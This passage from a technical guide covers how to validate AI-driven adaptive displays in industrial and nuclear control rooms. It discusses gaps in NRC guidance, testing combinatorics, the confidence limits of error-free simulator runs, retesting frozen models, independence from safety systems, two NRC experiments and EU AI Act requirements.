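The plant also decides which measures are pass/fail and which only help diagnose problems. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the plant has to resolve the problem before it accepts the design. A plant might make "no avoidable trip" pass/fail and use the number of screens opened for diagnosis.

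Much of the guidance is about keeping the test fair. Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios, in varying order. The testers assign scenarios deliberately, because random assignment evens out differences only when there are many crews. Participants train until their performance levels off, but they do not rehearse the test scenarios. A different group tries out the test first, and someone other than the original analyst checks the results. The NRC also wants a margin of error, since performance may vary more in a real plant than in a simulator. A crew that stops the level with ten seconds to spare meets the first criterion in the table, but that margin may be too small in a real plant.

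### Where the NRC's guidance falls short

In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (RIL-2020-06), Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes compared NUREG-0711 and the NRC's separate guidelines for display design with the features of adaptive systems to see whether the guidance was good enough for reviewing such systems. They found it suitable for some subjects and inadequate for many others.

| Subject | What the study concluded |
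|---|---|
| Deciding which tasks should adapt | Of four guidelines, one is sufficient, one needs more detail and two are insufficient. |
| Configurations | The guidance covers predefined roles, though it needs more detail. It does not properly cover how many configurations to have, how long each should last or what should change. |
| Triggers | Guidance is missing on which triggers to use and where to set their thresholds. |
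| Monitoring the automation | The guidance is sufficient, including for failures. |
| Controlling the automation | The guidance covers changes that operators request, but not the controls for overriding automatic ones. |
| Evaluation and validation | Of 13 guidelines, eight are sufficient, three need more detail and two are insufficient. |

Under one of the two weak guidelines on testing, the plant should list the operator's main tasks in each scenario. With adaptive automation, those tasks depend on the active configuration. The other guideline covers comparisons between designs, which should include the automation's effects on workload and awareness.

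An especially awkward gap is that reviewers can check whether operators get the required notice of an automatic change, but have no specific guidance on the override control operators would use to stop it.

Two of the more favourable conclusions Higgins and colleagues reached are less convincing for AI. They judged the general guidance on failures sufficient because they found no failures unique to adaptive systems, but a learned model can produce the wrong output in an unfamiliar upset even when no part of the system has failed. They also concluded that adaptation did not affect the rules for defining scenarios or designing the test. Those rules work best when every crew uses the same display, and an adaptive display may respond differently to each crew.

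Reviewers can still evaluate an adaptive display despite the missing guidance. Higgins and colleagues suggest that they adapt existing criteria, apply general human factors principles, examine the applicant's own tests, and make sure the final validation covers every issue that lacks guidance. This approach is practical, but it relies heavily on the tests.

O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) have since revised the display design guidelines, so the study's conclusions about configurations, triggers and controls apply to an older edition. The study examined the 2012 revision of NUREG-0711, which is still current.

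### How adaptation multiplies the work

Ten readings that an AI can show or hide independently give 1,024 displays. Testing each one for 15 minutes would take a crew 256 hours. Repeating this for 20 plant conditions, such as start-up and falling gas pressure, would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Even that would not cover the changes from one display to another, which are what confuse people. There are just over a million possible changes (1,024 × 1,023).

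Software testers often deal with such numbers through pairwise testing, which covers every combination of any two settings. For ten readings, six carefully chosen displays are enough. For any two readings, at least one of the six displays shows both, at least one shows neither, and each reading appears at least once without the other. These few tests can find drawing errors, such as when hiding a pressure reading also removes the label from the valve. But they can miss a problem that occurs only when three particular readings are hidden, and they don't show how a crew will interpret the display.

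When AI generates the layout, there is no fixed list of possible screens. A tester can report that crews used 200 generated screens successfully, but not what share of the possible screens that is, and the next request may produce a screen that nobody has seen.

Adaptation also makes it harder to compare crews. Suppose the system copies the pressure trend into the panel when an operator leaves a high-level alarm unanswered for two minutes. Only slow crews will see the trend. If a slow crew and a quick crew then find the fault at the same time, the trend may have helped the slow crew or made no difference. The testers should record what each crew saw. They should also run some scenarios in which they force the same change for every crew, to test how crews handle it, and others in which the system adapts on its own, to test whether the trigger works.

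Test results also depend on what the adaptive display is compared with. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation tends to lower workload compared with manual work but raise it compared with fixed automation. An adaptive display should therefore be tested against a good fixed display with the same readings available, since an old, cluttered one would be too easy to outperform.

### What sixty clean runs prove

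Suppose crews complete 60 independent simulator runs, each with one automatic display change, and nobody makes a mode error. The true error rate could still be about 5 per cent.

If the chance of an error in each run is p, the chance of seeing none in 60 runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

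A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean runs. The table shows how slowly the limit falls.

| Runs without an error | Highest error rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the display changes six times in a 12-hour shift, an error rate of 5 per cent means about one mode error every three or four shifts. Most of these errors would probably be harmless, but few plants would knowingly approve that rate. A single error in the 60 runs would raise the limit to 7.7 per cent.

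The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Twelve crews doing five runs each do not provide 60 independent results, because a crew that understands the display in its first run will probably understand it in the fifth. Statisticians adjust for this by including the correlation between runs by the same crew. With an invented but plausible correlation of 0.3, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. Adding crews would therefore help more than giving the same crews more runs, but a plant may have only five or six crews.

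The limit also applies only to the situations tested. Sixty error-free start-ups provide very little evidence about how the display would perform during a gas-pressure fault. Simulator runs are better for finding flaws than for proving that errors are rare, so testers should use many of them for the situations most likely to cause trouble.

Approval therefore requires more than a count of clean runs. O'Hara and Higgins describe a promising approach called a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Skraaning and Strand proposed a version for nuclear control rooms in 2015, in which the validation team considers the worst performance as well as the average, looks for patterns across crews, and explains conflicting results. For the separator, model checking could support the claim that the display always shows when data are stale, and simulator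 runs could support the claim that crews notice.

### Making the display small enough to test

Designers can make testing much easier by giving the AI less to change. If the separator has five approved layouts instead of 1,024, the AI can make only 20 different switches between them. Five layouts in 20 plant conditions make 100 combinations, which a crew could test in 25 hours at 15 minutes each. Several crews could divide the combinations, with every crew testing the most dangerous ones.

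Limiting what the AI may hide does the most to reduce the number of displays to test. If seven of the ten readings must always stay visible, only eight displays remain. If all ten must stay, the AI can change only the reserved panel, and a mistake there cannot remove the pressure reading. The approved templates and phrases that make model checking practical also give testers a complete list of what the panel can show.

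The approved display must also stay the same after the test. Plants can freeze the model so that it does not learn from new data or change when the supplier releases an update. This is not enough on its own, because a language model's output also depends on its instructions, its settings and the data it receives, and a changed threshold can alter the display as much as a new model can. The plant should record all of these, along with the model, as one approved version that it can restore. A plant may be unable to freeze a model that runs on a supplier's servers unless the contract guarantees it.

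A frozen model gets out of date when the plant replaces a pump or starts processing oil from a new well, so it has to be updated. The amount of retesting should depend on what changed.

| Change | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|
| A trend gets a clearer label | Check the templates and show the label to a few operators. |
| A trigger threshold moves from 60 to 62 per cent | Replay old plant data and count how often the display would now change. |
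| The supplier retrains the model | Replay old upsets with both versions, review every difference, and repeat the hardest simulator scenarios. |
| The AI gains a new layout or may hide another reading | Repeat the model checking and the relevant crew validation. |

Replay is easy to run because it needs no crew. If the old and new models choose different trends in 30 of 1,000 recorded upsets, engineers and operators can examine all 30. The new version can then run in the live plant for a few weeks with its choices hidden, while the approved version stays on the screen. Neither method shows how operators would have reacted to the new choices, so major changes still need a simulator.

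The NRC's guidance on plant modifications says that many small changes disrupt operations less than one large one, but can leave a control room inconsistent and operators undertrained. It also warns that several minor design problems can together have a serious effect. A plant that approves ten small updates one by one should therefore occasionally test them together, even if each passed its own test.

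Finally, the AI must stay separate from the safety system. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires the safety system to be independent enough of ordinary control that a control fault does not compromise the safety function. The separator's trip at 85 per cent should have its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve. The AI may read the safety system's status through a one-way connection, but it must not be able to change a trip limit or delay a trip.

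Keeping the safety system separate from the adaptive display protects the shutdown, but a confusing display can still make the operator less likely to prevent the need for one. Plants often count the operator's response to an alarm as one layer of protection. Suppose the high-level alarm sounds ten times a year, the operator fails to prevent the need for a shutdown one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in 100. The level then gets past both layers about once a century. If a confusing display doubles the operator's failures, this happens about once every 50 years, even though the safety system is unchanged. The plant's risk analysis should include this effect.

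### Asking about the plant and the display separately

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by freezing the simulator and asking participants about the situation. In a method that Mica Endsley introduced in the 1980s, the simulation stops at moments participants cannot predict and the screens go blank. The scenario resumes once participants have answered, and the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's records.

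For an adaptive display, the questions need to cover two subjects.

| | About the process | About the display |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | Is the vessel pressure rising, steady or falling? | Which layout is active? |
| What it means | Why is the outlet valve so far open? | Why did the system add the pressure trend? |
| What comes next | Will the level reach the alarm in the next ten minutes? | What will make the layout return to normal? |

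Testers should report the two scores separately. Suppose one operator gets 90 per cent of the process questions and 40 per cent of the display questions right, and another gets 65 per cent of each. Both average 65 per cent, but the first understands the separator and may be about to misread the screen, while the second has a more general problem.

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the research and found that adaptive automation improved situation awareness in some studies but not in others. They struggled to explain the difference because many studies did not specify whether they measured awareness of the overall system, the automation, or both.

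Freezing interrupts the work and tests what people remember, but a good operator may instead rely on knowing where to look. In a related method, evaluators leave the screen visible, ask a question during the work and time the answer. An operator who finds the pressure in two seconds has adequate access to it, even without remembering the number. Using both methods would help to distinguish a display that people understand from one that they have memorised. Every group should get the same questions at the same points, which did not happen in the formaldehyde experiment.

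Testers should also measure how long operators take to notice a change in configuration. They can ask operators to press a button when they see one, but this makes operators look for changes more than they normally would. Eye tracking is less intrusive, but an operator can look at the status strip without understanding it. Whatever the method, the results must include missed changes. If an operator notices six of ten changes after five seconds each and misses the other four, an average of five seconds is misleading. The share of changes noticed within a useful time, such as two minutes, is a better measure.

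The third measure is how well operators recover from a wrong adaptation, which the testers would have to cause deliberately. They could let the gas pressure fall while the panel shows trends that suggest a surge from the wells. They would then record when the operator first checks the pressure, when he or she stops relying on the panel, what wrong actions he or she takes before then, and how high the level rises. Other crews would face the same fault with the panel switched off. If crews with the misleading panel take eight minutes to find the fault and crews without it take three, the wrong adaptation has delayed them by five minutes of a possible 15.

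O'Hara and Higgins would also measure trust, teamwork and the loss of manual skill. A short test measures skill loss poorly because skills fade over months, so the plant would have to repeat some of the measurements after operators have used the display for a year.

### What two NRC experiments found

Two recent NRC experiments show how difficult such testing is even when the layout hardly changes. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports both studies of automated procedures on a simplified nuclear simulator. Each participant was a university student who worked with two members of the research team playing the rest of the crew.

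In the first experiment, 45 students followed an emergency procedure for a loss of power. They checked the state of equipment, watched instruments for changes and operated controls. They also had to tap any of 12 gauges that fell below 20 per cent. In one session, the automation needed their approval at each step. In the other, it went ahead unless they stopped it within a set time. The automation was right about 90 per cent of the time.

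With the more independent automation, students responded in an average of 7.3 seconds instead of 8.8. But they felt more time pressure, rating it 28 out of 100 instead of 19, and their brain and heart signals also suggested a higher workload. The researchers think that watching both the automation and the time limit may have added to the work. This supports the earlier doubts about giving operators a short time to veto the automation. According to the study's summary, students also responded faster to the gauges with this automation, but according to the detailed discussion, that difference was not statistically significant.

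The second experiment, with 31 students, came closer to changing the display. The automation drew a blue box around either the exact control the student needed or a larger group containing it. The exact box was meant to make the work easier, but it had no significant effect on accuracy or speed. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Students noticed only about 60 per cent of the gauge changes, even though they rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100. A low workload score is therefore poor evidence that operators will notice a change elsewhere on the screen.

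The study also shows how a measure can mislead. Watkins and colleagues define dependence on automation as the share of steps in which a person followed its recommendation, and report about 94 per cent for checking tasks. But their formula also counts steps in which students correctly rejected a wrong recommendation, so it measures accuracy instead. Two of the 17 checking recommendations were wrong, so a student who blindly accepted all 17 would score 88 per cent, while one who caught both mistakes would score 100. The 47 per cent reported for watching instruments is not comparable, because for that task the formula counts only responses made through the procedure screen.

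The researchers made the simulator repeatable by removing the physics, so the simulated plant did not change over time as a real one would. That suits a study of procedure steps but would not work for the separator's pressure fault, in which each action changes what happens next. They also suggest that faster responses may come with lower situation awareness, but they did not measure it.

O'Hara and Higgins have similar doubts about most of the experiments in their review, because the simulations were much simpler than a plant and novices approach decisions differently from professionals. Watkins and colleagues reply that novices and former operators showed similar workload in earlier tests of simple procedure steps. This is a fair defence of using novices to study workload, but a much weaker one for studying trust or the ability to recognise a misleading display, because both depend on knowing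 the plant. Testing with students is useful for rejecting bad designs early and cheaply, but the final test needs the operators who will use the display.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. The status strip and the freeze, switch-off and restore controls would help meet these requirements. Article 14 does not set a pass mark for them, such as a maximum time for operators to notice a change.

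The Act covers plants in two main ways. First, it lists high-risk uses, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A power station, including a nuclear one, can therefore fall under the Act, but the list does not include oil refining or chemical production. Second, the Act covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. A refinery could therefore fall under the Act through its equipment.

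The Act's definition of a safety component includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. An AI that decides which alarms operators hear could well meet this definition, but one that copies trends into a spare panel probably doesn't. The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow preparatory tasks, but the supplier must document why the exemption applies.

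The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A Commission proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so plants should take their deadline from the amended Act rather than the proposal.

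The Act also requires a new assessment after any substantial change that the original assessment did not foresee. If the supplier planned for the system to keep learning and documented the permitted changes in advance, those changes do not count as substantial. These rules favour approved limits and planned retests over open-ended learning.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as pumps and compressors, along with their safety components. It requires an independent assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Suppliers must also make installed versions of safety software traceable. A display panel that only advises the operator would not normally perform a safety function, and a separator vessel is pressure equipment, not machinery. The regulation becomes relevant if the AI that adapts the display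 can also, for example, stop a compressor to protect people.

Nuclear regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI. US regulations require control rooms to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles, and NRC staff use NUREG-0711 to judge whether they do. The NRC's research reports, including RIL-2020-06 and the student experiments, are neither binding nor regulatory guidance. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint considerations for AI in nuclear plants. These relate scrutiny to how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be, but they give no numerical criteria for approving a display.

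The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) gives its staff interim guidance on matching the size of a review to the design. An adaptive panel beside a complete fixed display should need a smaller review than an AI that draws the whole screen. The applicant would still have to show that operators can recognise when the panel is wrong and carry on without it.
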